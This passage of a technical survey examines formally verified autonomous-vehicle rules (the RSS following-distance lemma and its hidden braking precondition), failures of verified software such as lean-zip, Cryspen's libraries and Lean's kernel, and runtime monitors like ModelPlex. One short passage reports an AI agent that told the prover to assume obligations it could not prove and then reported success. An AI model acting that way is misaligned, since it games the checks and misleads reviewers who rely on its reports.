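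The correction follows from the same reasoning with symbols. At the end of the response time, the follower is faster than the leader by

u = v_r − v_f + (a + b_max)ρ

and it has gained (v_r − v_f)ρ + ½(a + b_max)ρ². From then on the difference in speed falls at the rate b_min − b_max, so it reaches zero after u/(b_min − b_max) seconds. In that time the follower gains a further u²/(2(b_min − b_max)). The gap therefore has to be at least

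d_mid = (v_r − v_f)ρ + ½(a + b_max)ρ² + u² / (2(b_min − b_max))

Koopman and colleagues use the larger of d_min and d_mid when the follower has the stronger brakes and is the faster car at the end of the response time. Otherwise, they keep the original formula.

Their correction should also require that both cars are still moving when their speeds become equal, which happens only if the follower stops before the leader. Suppose a follower travelling at 25 metres per second, able to brake at 0.6 g, approaches a leader travelling at 5 metres per second, able to brake at 0.5 g. The corrected formula as printed gives a safe distance of 303 metres. But the leader stops after about one second, before their speeds can match, so the original answer of 70 metres is right. The error is safe and affects none of the figures in the table, but it would make a car keep a longer distance than necessary.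 *ScenePilot* (2026), which describes a program that generates dangerous traffic situations for testing, derives the same correction without a response time. It also takes the larger of the two distances and omits the same condition.

The missing 2.2 metres would matter little in most traffic, because few cars drive that close at speed. The problem arises when engineers fit b_max to the vehicle ahead so that the autonomous car can follow more closely. A single, cautious set of parameters avoids it, because b_max will then be higher than b_min.

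### What the lemma assumes

The first version of the Mobileye paper used one braking limit for both cars, and with equal braking the gap can never be smallest in the middle of the manoeuvre. A 2018 revision gave the cars separate braking rates, b_min for the follower and b_max for the leader, and the result now holds in general only if b_min is less than b_max. Neither the revised lemma nor the definition it refers to states this condition. It appears only inside the proof, in a sentence about how quickly the follower slows down, so a reader who takes only the formula from the lemma will not see it. The proof uses the condition to show that once the two cars reach the same speed, the leader is the slower one from then on, so the gap must be smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. If the follower brakes harder than the leader, the follower is the slower one after that point,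 and the gap can be smallest in the middle of the manoeuvre.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the same rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. Their theorem lists its preconditions at the top. The response time and the follower's maximum acceleration are positive, the cars start at a safe distance, and

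0 < b_min < b_max

The case with brakes of 0.6 g and 0.3 g fails this last condition. The theorem has the form "if these conditions hold, the cars never collide", so it is true whatever happens to cars that do not meet the conditions. It therefore gives no information about a follower with better brakes than its leader.

The central step of the proof shows what the inequality does. Strauss and Mitsch use a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true through every cycle of the controller. Theirs has two parts: the follower is behind the leader, and the follower's stopping point is behind the leader's stopping point. Imagine the gap closing to zero while the second part still holds. Both cars are then in the same place, so the follower must have the shorter stopping distance:

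v_r² / (2b_min) ≤ v_f² / (2b_max)

If b_min is less than b_max, the inequality requires v_r to be less than v_f at contact. The follower would then be the slower car, so the gap would be opening and the follower could not have been about to pass through the leader. But if b_min is 0.6 g and b_max is 0.3 g, the inequality allows the follower to be up to 41% faster at contact. The cars can then collide even though their stopping points are in the right order.

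Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the distance is optimal. If the cars start any closer than d_min, some permitted sequence of accelerating and braking ends in a collision. The formula therefore gives exactly the minimum safe distance when the preconditions hold, and the result can be too small only if one of them fails.

Theorems normally exclude some cases. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) excludes starting positions from which a crash is already unavoidable, because no controller could guarantee safety there. The exclusion of strong brakes is harder to justify, since a controller could easily handle that case by keeping a few more metres of distance. People who apply the theorem need to know about this condition. A theorem prover helps because it rejects any proof that relies on an unstated inequality.

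People can also find the condition by restating the argument carefully. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the logic of the rules, states the inequality as an assumption and calls it "crucial". He lists four ways the two cars' speeds can compare over time and notes that the list is complete only if the inequality holds. He also describes b_min as the follower's hardest comfortable braking and b_max as the leader's emergency braking, which makes the inequality seem natural. His example values, taken from an earlier calibration study, are 4 and 8 metres per second squared, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. At 25 metres per second, they give a gap of about 50 metres.

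A designer can always satisfy the precondition by assuming a high enough limit on the leader's braking. For the leader that brakes at 0.3 g and the follower that brakes at 0.6 g, the designer could assume that the leader might brake slightly harder than 0.6 g. The theorem then applies, since the real leader stays within the assumed limit, but the required gap rises from 2.2 metres to about 19 metres.

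### Friction, slopes and bends

The formula treats b_min and b_max as known numbers, but friction between the tyres and the road limits both. Strauss and Mitsch leave out tyre friction because, with it, the equations of motion would no longer have simple solutions and the proof would need more advanced methods. Koopman and colleagues describe the problems this omission hides.

A downhill slope reduces braking because it lowers the force that presses the car onto the road, which reduces friction in proportion, and because part of gravity pulls the car downhill. On a road that falls one metre in every ten, a car whose tyres would allow 0.6 g on the flat can brake at only about 0.5 g. If the coefficient of friction is 0.1, as it might be on ice, the downhill pull on the same road cancels the braking force. The car cannot slow down, so b_min is zero and no following distance is long enough.

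Bends also reduce the friction available for braking, because the tyres have to supply the sideways force that turns the car. A car travelling at 25 metres per second around a level bend with a radius of 200 metres needs about 0.32 g to turn. If the tyres can supply 0.6 g in total, about 0.51 g is left for braking, since the braking and turning forces act at right angles. Banked bends make the calculation harder.

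Other assumptions concern the follower's condition. Brakes fade when they overheat, puddles can wet them, and tyres lose tread. Suppose that in the worked case some combination of these lowers the follower's braking from 0.5 g to 0.4 g. The required gap rises to 56.6 metres, but the car has kept a gap of only 38.8 metres. In the worst case it hits the stationary leader at nearly 12 metres per second, or about 43 kilometres per hour.

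The leader's braking is even harder to know. Its owner may have fitted better brakes or stickier tyres, and because the coefficient of friction can exceed 1 for some materials, physics does not limit braking to 1 g. A leader that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could manage. On a snowy road, the leader's tyres may run in a cleared track while the follower's, slightly to one side, are on ice. Measuring the road's average friction would not reveal this difference.

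Conditions can also change during the manoeuvre. A wet road may freeze, or a lorry may spill its load, as in the slime eel spill that Koopman and colleagues cite. The same paper describes two cars crossing an icy valley. The leader slides through the bottom and partway up the far side, then slides backwards into the follower, which has kept a long distance but cannot stop on the ice either. The leader's backward slide breaks the assumption that cars never reverse. RSS has a separate rule for cars moving towards each other, but that rule also depends on working brakes.

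Hasuo's version of the proof openly excludes the case where a comet strikes the lead vehicle and brings it to a sudden halt, on the ground that nobody would hold the follower responsible. It is reasonable to exclude comets for that reason, but a safety assessor has to deal with ordinary hazards such as ice, worn tyres and wet brakes, whoever is to blame.

### Many narrow domains

Koopman and colleagues considered putting probabilities for all these quantities into the formula, but rejected this because it would lose much of the benefit of a proof. They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, called micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry motorways at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another icy roads on steep hills. Each has strict limits on the relevant quantities, so engineers can calculate a worst case for that part alone. Software on the car estimates the current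 conditions and selects the part that applies. If conditions fall outside all the normal parts, the car switches to a defensive mode, which usually means stopping.

The car can base the selection on more than measurements. If temperatures were freezing after rain, it would switch to a domain that allows for patches of ice, even if the cameras had detected none. If a ball rolled into the street, it would slow down sharply in case a child followed. A manufacturer could start with a few very cautious domains, with speeds below 20 kilometres per hour in most conditions, and add more permissive ones as engineers validate them.

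Separate proofs for narrow domains add little mathematically, because the theorem already covers every set of values that satisfies its preconditions. Each proof mostly substitutes one domain's limits into the theorem. But the proofs make those limits explicit and narrow enough to test. Engineers can take a car to a surface at the edge of a domain and check the worst case with real brakes.

Dividing the conditions this finely also makes the gap in the original lemma matter more. The full table has 42 combinations of braking limits. In eight of them, the follower's guaranteed braking is stronger than the leader's maximum, and the original formula gives too short a distance. Engineers who used the narrow domains with the uncorrected formula would therefore introduce an error that a single cautious setting avoids. The table also covers only one pair of speeds, and a real system would need to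 divide the speeds of both cars as well.

The greatest difficulty is choosing the right domain. Koopman and colleagues say that their method does not remove uncertainty but confines it to whether the real conditions lie within the limits of the selected domain. That question is clearer than whether the car is safe, but answering it still depends on cameras, weather reports, maps and guesses about another vehicle's brakes. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of selecting and changing domains to future work.

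Changing domains can be dangerous. Suppose the car in the worked case drives from a dry road onto ice, where it can count on only 0.1 g of braking while the leader might still manage 0.3 g. The safe gap increases from 38.8 metres to 263.8. If the car slows to 20 metres per second while the leader continues at 25, it needs about 139 metres, which is still 100 more than it has. The gap grows by 5 metres per second, so the car needs 20 seconds and some 400 metres of road to make up the shortfall. Neither the proof for the dry domain nor the proof for the icy one covers those 20 seconds. Koopman and colleagues recommend switching early when the car can foresee the change, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather. This works when a map or thermometer can predict the ice. Otherwise, the car would have to keep the longer distance all the time, which the narrow domains were supposed to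 avoid.

We think the proposal is a good way to organise the evidence, mainly because it gives testers definite limits to check. It does not yet provide a guarantee for a whole journey.

### Changes since 2019

Researchers have since extended the rules. Hasuo lists versions that let the follower swerve as well as brake, that balance safety against progress, and that tolerate errors in what the car perceives. Haydon and colleagues describe an extension whose proof also covers reaching a goal, such as pulling over and stopping at a chosen place. For intersections, their program automatically works out the conditions under which a given response is safe. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) applies the following-distance formula to air taxis flying one behind another, but warns that the rule guarantees nothing about traffic flow. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive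 Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the rules to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle.

Hasuo also suggests a way to use an incomplete set of rules. A complicated controller drives the car until an RSS condition is about to fail, and a simple one then takes over and makes the proper response. The proof has to cover only the simple controller and the switch between the two. In situations that no rule covers yet, the complicated controller drives as well as it can. Hasuo calls proven rules "irrevocable" and expects them to remain useful for decades. This is right about the theorems as long as people keep the conditions attached to them, but the 2019 correction shows that the formula on its own may need revision.

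*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the change that bears most directly on friction. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, uses the front camera's view to label the road surface as dry, wet or snowy and to report the weather, time of day and lighting. The system converts the surface label into a coefficient of friction and replaces b_min with the braking that this friction allows, up to the mechanical limit of the brakes. In effect, the model chooses among a small number of narrow domains. The system also adds a margin to the following distance when visibility is poor, and it makes braking and steering share the available friction so that it does not assume full braking is available in a bend.

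Yang and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, where a lead vehicle braked hard to a stop in 18 runs under each of three sets of conditions. The adaptive system completed all 54 runs. A controller with the same safety limits, but fixed for a dry road and good visibility, succeeded in every dry run but only half of the runs on snow. Most of its failures on snow were lane departures. It kept enough distance to stop, but it steered and braked too hard for the snow.

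These results support the view that fixed braking assumptions were the weak point, and that a car can adapt them before it loses grip. They are less informative about real roads, because the simulator uses only three levels of friction and the researchers set the system's three values to match them. The system has no label for ice. On simulated images held back from training, the model identified the surface correctly 99.4% of the time. If its errors were independent, a car that checks every two seconds would get a wrong label about once every six minutes, although not every wrong label would be dangerous. The system also keeps the original comparison of stopping distances, without the 2019 correction, so engineers who use it would still have to check which car has the better brakes.

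## Where have formally verified systems failed?

The gap in the RSS lemma is one case of a verified result that needed correcting. Most of the others come from software, because engineers have verified far more software than cars or drones and can test it much more cheaply. The faults are of several types:

- **Wrong specification:** the formal statement differs from what people needed.
- **Missing scope:** the fault is in a part of the system, or concerns a property, that no theorem covers.
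- **False assumption about the surroundings:** the theorem depends on a condition, such as a limit on braking, that does not hold.
- **Trusted computing base:** the fault is in hardware, a compiler or runtime code.
- **Faulty proof tool:** the tool accepts a proof that it should reject.

Proof tools are also part of the trusted computing base, but they have a separate entry because a bug in one casts doubt on the theorem itself.

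### A compression program

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so people can write a program in it and prove theorems about that program. Ten AI agents used Lean to write and verify lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of the main theorems is that compressing data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data.

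In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes testing lean-zip in April 2026 by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks it. An AI agent ran the tests. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, in case evidence that the code was verified made the agent stop early. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times. They found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, such as reading or writing outside the space reserved for some data, but they exposed two bugs.

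The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes of memory. It calculated this sum with 64-bit integers, which start again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes can declare that its contents are 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes long, and then

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23

which the computer stores as 23. The runtime would reserve 23 bytes, and the program could then copy data past the end of them. Every proof in Lean assumes that the runtime is correct, so this fault was in the trusted computing base, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

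The other bug was in the code that lean-zip uses to read ZIP file headers. This code allocated as much memory as the header declared, without checking that number against the actual file size, so a tiny file with a declared size of several exabytes crashed the program. The ordinary unzip program makes this check. Lean-zip's proofs did not cover any of the header code.

The theorems only partly explain the clean result for the verified code. The fuzzing tools detect crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents many of these in any program, verified or not. The tests therefore give less evidence about whether the verified code always produces the right output. The theorem that decompression recovers the original data also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker can send any file.

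### A dispute over verified cryptography

libcrux and hpke-rs are cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen, which has verified many of libcrux's core modules. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in them that escaped verification. Nine were in unverified code. In one of these, some versions of the code put bytes in the wrong order, which caused real decryption failures in a component of the messaging app Signal. Another was a 32-bit message counter that returned to zero when it overflowed, so that the library would encrypt two messages with a number that must never repeat. An attacker can exploit such a repeat to forge messages. The overflow happens only after about 4.3 billion messages, so ordinary testing would be very unlikely to reach it.

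The other four were in verified specification and proof code. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, published by Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, details three of them. One concerns ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM shortens certain numbers to *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand *x*, the program must calculate 3329*x*/2^*d* and round to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually do this by adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the remainder. Half the divisor is 2^(*d*−1), but the specification added 1664, which is the right constant for shortening, where the divisor is 3329. With *d* = 1, the specification expands 0 to 832 instead of 0.

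Symbolic Software lists five values of *d* and says that the specification and the standard disagree on every input for each of them. This is slightly overstated, because for *d* = 11 the two formulas differ on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs. The error is real, though, and had been in the file since its first version.

Cryspen's program used the correct formula, but its specification used a wrong one. The mismatch went undetected because the build settings made the prover accept the relevant proofs without checking them. The same settings also hid that the specification of encryption lacked a step the program correctly included.

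The third error was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. Someone had apparently copied the one-bit version without changing the bound. The project's documentation listed the module as fully verified, but the build skipped slow proofs by default and never checked the lemma. This error does not fit any of the five types. The prover would presumably have rejected the lemma if someone had run the proof.

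Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, before Symbolic Software published these three errors. He wrote that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code and that the known bugs were in unverified parts, including one he had introduced himself in code for a particular type of processor. He added that libcrux was a young, pre-release library whose documentation stated which modules and properties Cryspen had proved. In its *Security Policy*, Cryspen now promises a security advisory for every release that includes bug fixes, starting in February 2026.

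If "verified code" means the program that users run, the errors in the two ML-KEM specifications do not contradict Bhargavan, and "vulnerability" seems too strong a word for them. But the documentation claimed proofs that nobody had checked, and users had no easy way to know this. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind the criticism, but its tone should be treated with caution because Kobeissi has a commercial interest in finding such problems and the two companies were already in open conflict.

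Kobeissi also compared libcrux with a verified library from Amazon Web Services and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed considerably in how clearly they documented the limits of verification and how they ran the proofs in automated builds. In a later paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi criticises verification that "is performed but covers less than it appears to cover". The paper examines the tool that translates Cryspen's programs into the prover's language (Symbolic Software, *The Verification Facade*, 2026).

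### Properties that nobody stated

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified under human supervision. The prover broke the verification into 49,280 statements, called proof obligations, and proved all of them, but the software still had serious defects.

One mistake was in FrodoKEM, another method for exchanging keys, which comes in several sizes. The agent's program packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The program passed the smallest size's known-answer tests, which compare its output with published correct answers, but the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

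For FrodoKEM, the prover had shown only that the program was free of run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array. No theorem stated what the encoding should produce. Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the specification is better described as incomplete. Reviewers who checked only whether the proved properties were right would have found no errors in them.

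Testing against an independent program, OpenSSH, exposed a fault in the same collection's SSH program, which makes secure connections between computers. The standard derives each session key from four items in a fixed order, but the agent swapped two of them. The opening exchange did not depend on that order, so it appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet failed. Two copies of the faulty program would have derived the same wrong key and communicated normally, so testing them against each other would have missed the fault.

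Researchers had proved that the four-message handshake in WPA2, the usual security protocol for Wi-Fi at the time, kept the session key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could cause the third message to be resent, which made a device reinstall the same key and reset its packet counter. The device then encrypted new packets with numbers it had already used, so the attacker could decrypt some of the traffic without learning the key. The secrecy theorem was still true, but its model did not include the step of installing the key, so it could not rule out a device installing the same key twice.

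ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn. Because its decision table is very large, researchers proposed replacing it with a set of small neural networks. Others then proved properties of the networks, for example that one of them advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. A property like this covers only one piece of advice, but whether aircraft collide depends on a sequence of turns.

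In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed an early prototype of the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They found cases that ended in a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flew in a straight line. The earlier proofs about the networks were correct, but they did not show that the aircraft would stay apart.

### False assumptions about the surroundings

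Verified programs that run across several computers depend on assumptions about the network and the operating system. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three such systems in 2017 and found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it. Most were where verified code met unverified code, and none was in the verified protocols that coordinate the computers. Many broke an assumption the proof relied on. For example, one system could give inconsistent results if the network delivered the same message twice, as real networks sometimes do.

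Of the software cases, this is the most like a car on ice, but the network is much easier to deal with. A programmer can make the assumption true by numbering the messages and discarding any repeats, while an engineer has no similar way to control the friction of a road.

### Faults in the proof tools

Proof assistants rely on a kernel, a relatively small program that checks every proof. A kernel that accepts a proof of a contradiction will accept a proof of any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction. It could then certify that a drone always lands safely, whatever the drone's program does.

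In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with help from AI. The proof assistant Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel failed to check parts of a definition because they were missing from an intermediate version it generated. The independent checker nanoda did check those parts, but the copy used was a week old and had a different bug, so it accepted the proof too. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel one hour after receiving the bug report.

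In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) questioned whether a second checker is worth having. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and compared the extra checker to a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that a deliberate search had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. This is decent evidence for independent checking, although people found the mistakes by looking for bugs, not because someone had relied on a false theorem.

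Other parts of the software can mislead users even if the kernel is sound. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) used a bug in the function that cuts up strings of text to make Lean display a nonsensical proof as correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes four extra kernels that Lean's developers have since added. One of them, con-leche, has been proved unable to accept a contradiction, provided that a version of set theory is consistent. De Moura warns that bugs could remain in the compiler and runtime used to build it, and the lean-zip tests found the overflow in Lean's runtime.

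Other verification tools have similar faults. Donaldson (2026) recounts that researchers found fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, by giving it randomly generated programs. He and his collaborators also got commercial tools to "prove" that two hardware designs were equivalent when they were not. Manufacturers rely on these tools' results to approve designs. Even so, Donaldson says he is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools are very dangerous in practice. The Lean kernel bug partly supports his doubt, because a user could trigger it only by sending an unusual definition straight to the kernel, bypassing checks that would have caught it.

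Users can also misuse a sound tool. In an early version of Philipp's ML-KEM program, the AI agent could not prove some obligations, so it set the prover to assume them and then reported success. A human reviewer noticed this. As with Cryspen's unchecked lemma, the prover had followed its settings and instructions.

### How reliable is verified code?

Verification achieves more than these cases might suggest. Most of the faults were outside the part that the engineers had verified, and the verified parts have had very few.

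Bhargavan gives the longest record, for HACL*, a cryptographic library that he helped develop and that Firefox and Linux use. It has about 135,000 lines of generated code and another 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect it to different platforms. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C, which makes up only about 1% of the code. Bhargavan does not give a full count of the bugs, and he is not a neutral source, but outside projects have reviewed and tested the code for years.

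The best comparison comes from compilers. Csmith generates random C programs and checks whether different compilers give the same results. As Donaldson recounts, it found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream compilers GCC and LLVM. In 2011, its developers tried it on CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of programs. They found bugs in its unverified front end but, as kirancodes notes, none in its verified optimisation passes. This is stronger evidence than a low number of bugs in a single program, because the same testing method found many bugs in the unverified compilers.

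In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026) report that an automatic tool verified 11,970 functions in the Rust programming language's standard library against certain types of memory error. The verification project found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability, so the functions may already have been safe thanks to Rust's design and years of testing. A low number of faults in verified code is therefore not enough to show that verification removed faults. Cook and colleagues argue that the value of verification lies in the guarantee itself.

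The guarantee also has limits. The tool does not check for some types of error, such as two threads changing the same data at once. Without being given any conditions on their inputs, it passed 622 functions that Rust's developers had marked as potentially unsafe. Cook and colleagues say these functions may be harmless, or the tool may not check for the errors that make them unsafe. Someone would have to review them to find out. The project used random testing on 565 special processor operations that lacked formal models, and found two bugs in the existing code.

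In other projects, attempting a proof has exposed faults directly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that work to prove security properties of 123 libraries uncovered bugs that people had missed for years. Bugs fixed before release don't appear in a list of failures, so such a list understates what verification achieves.

### From software to cars and drones

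The table sorts the main cases by type. Unchecked proofs are a separate type because they don't fit well under wrong theorems or faulty tools.

| Type of fault | Examples | How people found it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | The rounding constant and missing encryption step in ML-KEM | Comparing the specification with the standard |
| Missing scope | lean-zip's header code, FrodoKEM's encoding, the SSH key, WPA2, ACAS Xu | Fuzzing, known-answer tests, independent programs, analysis of the whole system |
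| False assumption about the surroundings | Repeated network messages | Reading the code and testing |
| Trusted computing base | The overflow in Lean's runtime | Fuzzing |
| Faulty proof tool | Lean's kernel, nanoda, hardware equivalence checkers | AI-assisted search, fuzzing |
| Unchecked proof | Cryspen's 12-bit lemma, the assumed ML-KEM obligations | Human review |

The number of examples in each row doesn't reliably show how common each type of fault is, because researchers look for faults where their methods work best. Fuzzing, for instance, is very good at finding crashes. False assumptions about the surroundings are probably a much larger problem for autonomous machines than the table suggests, because these machines depend on more of their surroundings than a compression program does.

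Systems also differ in how much is left unverified. In HACL*, a thin unverified layer surrounds a large verified core. In a self-driving car with a verified braking controller, the proof covers only a small part and leaves out the cameras, neural networks, tyres and other drivers. The low number of faults in verified code is therefore a reason to trust the controller, but little reason to trust the whole car.

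Engineers can reduce how much of a program must be trusted without proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes proofs about Signal's security that apply directly to machine code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. The proofs take up about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves, which a team of people could read. For a car, the specifications would also have to describe roads, weather and pedestrians, and nobody could tell whether they were right just by reading them.

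Autonomous machines also have the faults of ordinary computers. Many run their neural networks on graphics processors, whose drivers may compile programs on the machine itself. Donaldson and a student found more than 50 bugs in compilers for these processors, most of them in commercial products.

The greatest practical difference is that autonomous systems are harder to test than the software in these cases. Most of the software tests were quick to run, and the tester could easily recognise a failure because the program crashed or its output differed from a published answer. If each landing takes one minute, a single drone would need about 200 years to match the number of times the fuzzers ran lean-zip in 19 hours. There is also no published list of correct answers for what a car should do at a crowded crossing.

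## How does a test show that a formal model is wrong?

A formal model of a car or a drone can partly replace a list of correct test results, because it rules out some of the results a test might record. If a test records a result that the model rules out, either the model is wrong or the engineers made a mistake when they compared it with the machine.

The logic is the schema of Li and colleagues read backwards. If the proof is correct and a test finds the operational guarantee *G* false, the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ cannot all have been true on that run:

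¬*G* ⇒ ¬*A*₁ ∨ ¬*A*₂ ∨ … ∨ ¬*A*ₙ

One such run is enough, however many successful runs came before it.

A test can show that a formal model is wrong without waiting for a collision to violate *G*, because each assumption has consequences that can be checked separately. In the worked example of following distance, the follower is assumed to brake at 0.5 g or more, so from 25 metres per second it should stop within 63.7 metres of starting to brake. Suppose that one wet morning it takes 79.6 metres on an empty road. It has then braked at only 0.4 g, so the assumption was false and the proof did not apply to that road, even though nobody was in danger. A crash would also have required a short gap and a leader braking hard at the same moment. Every hard stop tests the braking assumption, so evidence against it can appear long before an accident.

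Some alarms will not indicate danger. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, points out that a violated assumption need not mean that failure is near, because the system's current operation may not depend on that assumption. He thinks it is sometimes enough to log the violation and wait for a clearer sign of trouble.

A single observation can refute an assumption only if the assumption allows no exceptions. One miss doesn't refute the claim that a neural network misses at most one pedestrian in ten thousand, so engineers have to count misses over many encounters to test it.

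### Checking two successive readings

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method of the same name that turns a proved model into a runtime monitor. Their running example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller sets the flow *f* into the tank, which is negative when water drains out, and it sets the flow again after at most ε seconds. If *x* is the previous reading of the water level, *x*⁺ the current one, *t* the time between them and *m* the maximum level, the monitor checks that

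−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε,  *x*⁺ = *x* + *f t*,  0 ≤ *t* ≤ ε

and that neither reading is negative.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the level is 95 and ε is 10 seconds, so the controller may let in at most 0.5 litres per second. It sets the flow to 0.4, and ten seconds later the level should be 99 litres. If the reading is 99.8 instead, the test fails, because no run of the model leads from 95 to 99.8 with that flow. Perhaps the valve lets through more water than the controller set. A monitor that checked only for overflow would not detect this fault until the tank overflowed.

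Mitsch and Platzer derive such formulas with a theorem prover, because it is easy to get a detail wrong when writing them by hand. They start from the statement that some run of the model leads from the first reading to the second. Nobody can prove this before the readings exist, so the prover simplifies the statement before the system goes into service. It solves the equations of motion and removes the open choices until only arithmetic on the two readings remains. It also proves that the arithmetic implies the original statement. The onboard computer then only has to put in the numbers, which is fast enough to do at every step. Engineers could later apply the same formula to the logs of a whole fleet, if the logs contain the quantities it needs.

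The proof guarantees that if a pair of readings passes, some run of the model connects them. But the model may also allow a pair that fails, because the prover can replace the original statement with a stricter one that is easier to calculate, and because the monitor's arithmetic rounds in the cautious direction. An alarm is therefore strong evidence against the model, but engineers should check the failed pair against the original statement before they call the model refuted.

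Readings from real sensors would almost never satisfy the equation for *x*⁺ exactly. Engineers have to add tolerances to the model for errors in the sensor, the clock and the valve, and then prove safety again. The tolerances reduce false alarms, but they also hide any deviation that falls within them.

The method produces three kinds of monitor. A model monitor checks the last two readings against the whole model, as in the tank example. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors or valves, so that a safe command can replace a bad one. A prediction monitor checks whether a deviation of limited size could make the system unsafe before the next check. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent alarms from the model monitor as a sign that the model is inadequate and needs revision.

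### A monitor for following distance

Strauss and Mitsch used ModelPlex to derive a monitor from their proved version of the RSS rule. Let *d* be the current gap, d_min the safe gap from the RSS formula, and α_r and α_f the accelerations that the follower and the leader have just chosen. The other symbols are the same as before. The monitor accepts a reading if

*d* ≥ d_min,  −b_max ≤ α_r ≤ a  and  −b_max ≤ α_f ≤ a

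or if

*d* ≤ d_min,  α_r ≤ −b_min  and  α_f ≥ −b_max

When the gap is safe, both cars may do anything within their limits. When the gap is short, the follower has to brake at b_min or harder, and the leader may do anything except brake harder than b_max. A stopped car may stay stopped, and neither car may reverse.

The printed formula is missing a minus sign before the leader's limit in the second case, so it would require the leader to accelerate hard whenever the gap is short. The paper's description of the rule makes the intended meaning clear. A monitor built from the printed formula would raise an alarm at the first short gap behind a car driving at a steady speed, so a few minutes of testing would reveal the error.

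The table shows the monitor applied to four readings. Both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, with the same limits as in the worked example, so d_min is 38.8 metres.

| Gap | Follower | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Accelerates at 0.1 g | Brakes at 0.2 g | Pass |
| 35 m | Brakes at 0.5 g | Brakes at 0.7 g | Pass |
| 35 m | Accelerates at 0.1 g | Keeps a steady speed | Alarm |
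| 60 m | Keeps a steady speed | Brakes at 0.9 g | Alarm |

The two alarms indicate different faults. A follower that accelerates with a gap of 35 metres is breaking the rule, so its controller is faulty, but the model may still be correct. A leader that brakes at 0.9 g shows that the model is wrong to assume leaders brake at no more than 0.7 g. With a gap of 60 metres there would still be no collision, because a leader braking at 0.9 g requires a gap of only 48.9 metres even in the worst case. Engineers can therefore discover the false assumption from a journey without a collision.

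Strauss and Mitsch tested the monitor on a simulated follower that accelerated as hard as it could whenever its controller allowed. The controller was faulty and allowed one more step of acceleration after the follower should have begun to brake. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, and the follower later ran into the leader. The follower would have avoided the collision if it had begun the proper response at the alarm. The alarm also showed which condition had failed, which makes the mistake in the controller easier to find.

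They add a rule for finding flaws in a model that nobody has yet proved safe. If a simulation ends in a collision and the monitor has raised no earlier alarm, the model is faulty, because it allowed every step that led to the collision. They give no example, but the gap in the original RSS lemma provides one. A car that can brake at 0.6 g follows one metre behind a car that can brake at only 0.3 g, both travelling at 25 metres per second. The formula gives a safe distance of zero. If the leader brakes fully and the follower accelerates at 0.3 g, the cars are 26 centimetres apart after half a second. The formula still gives zero, so a second check also passes and the follower may keep accelerating. The cars collide less than a tenth of a second later, without any alarm.

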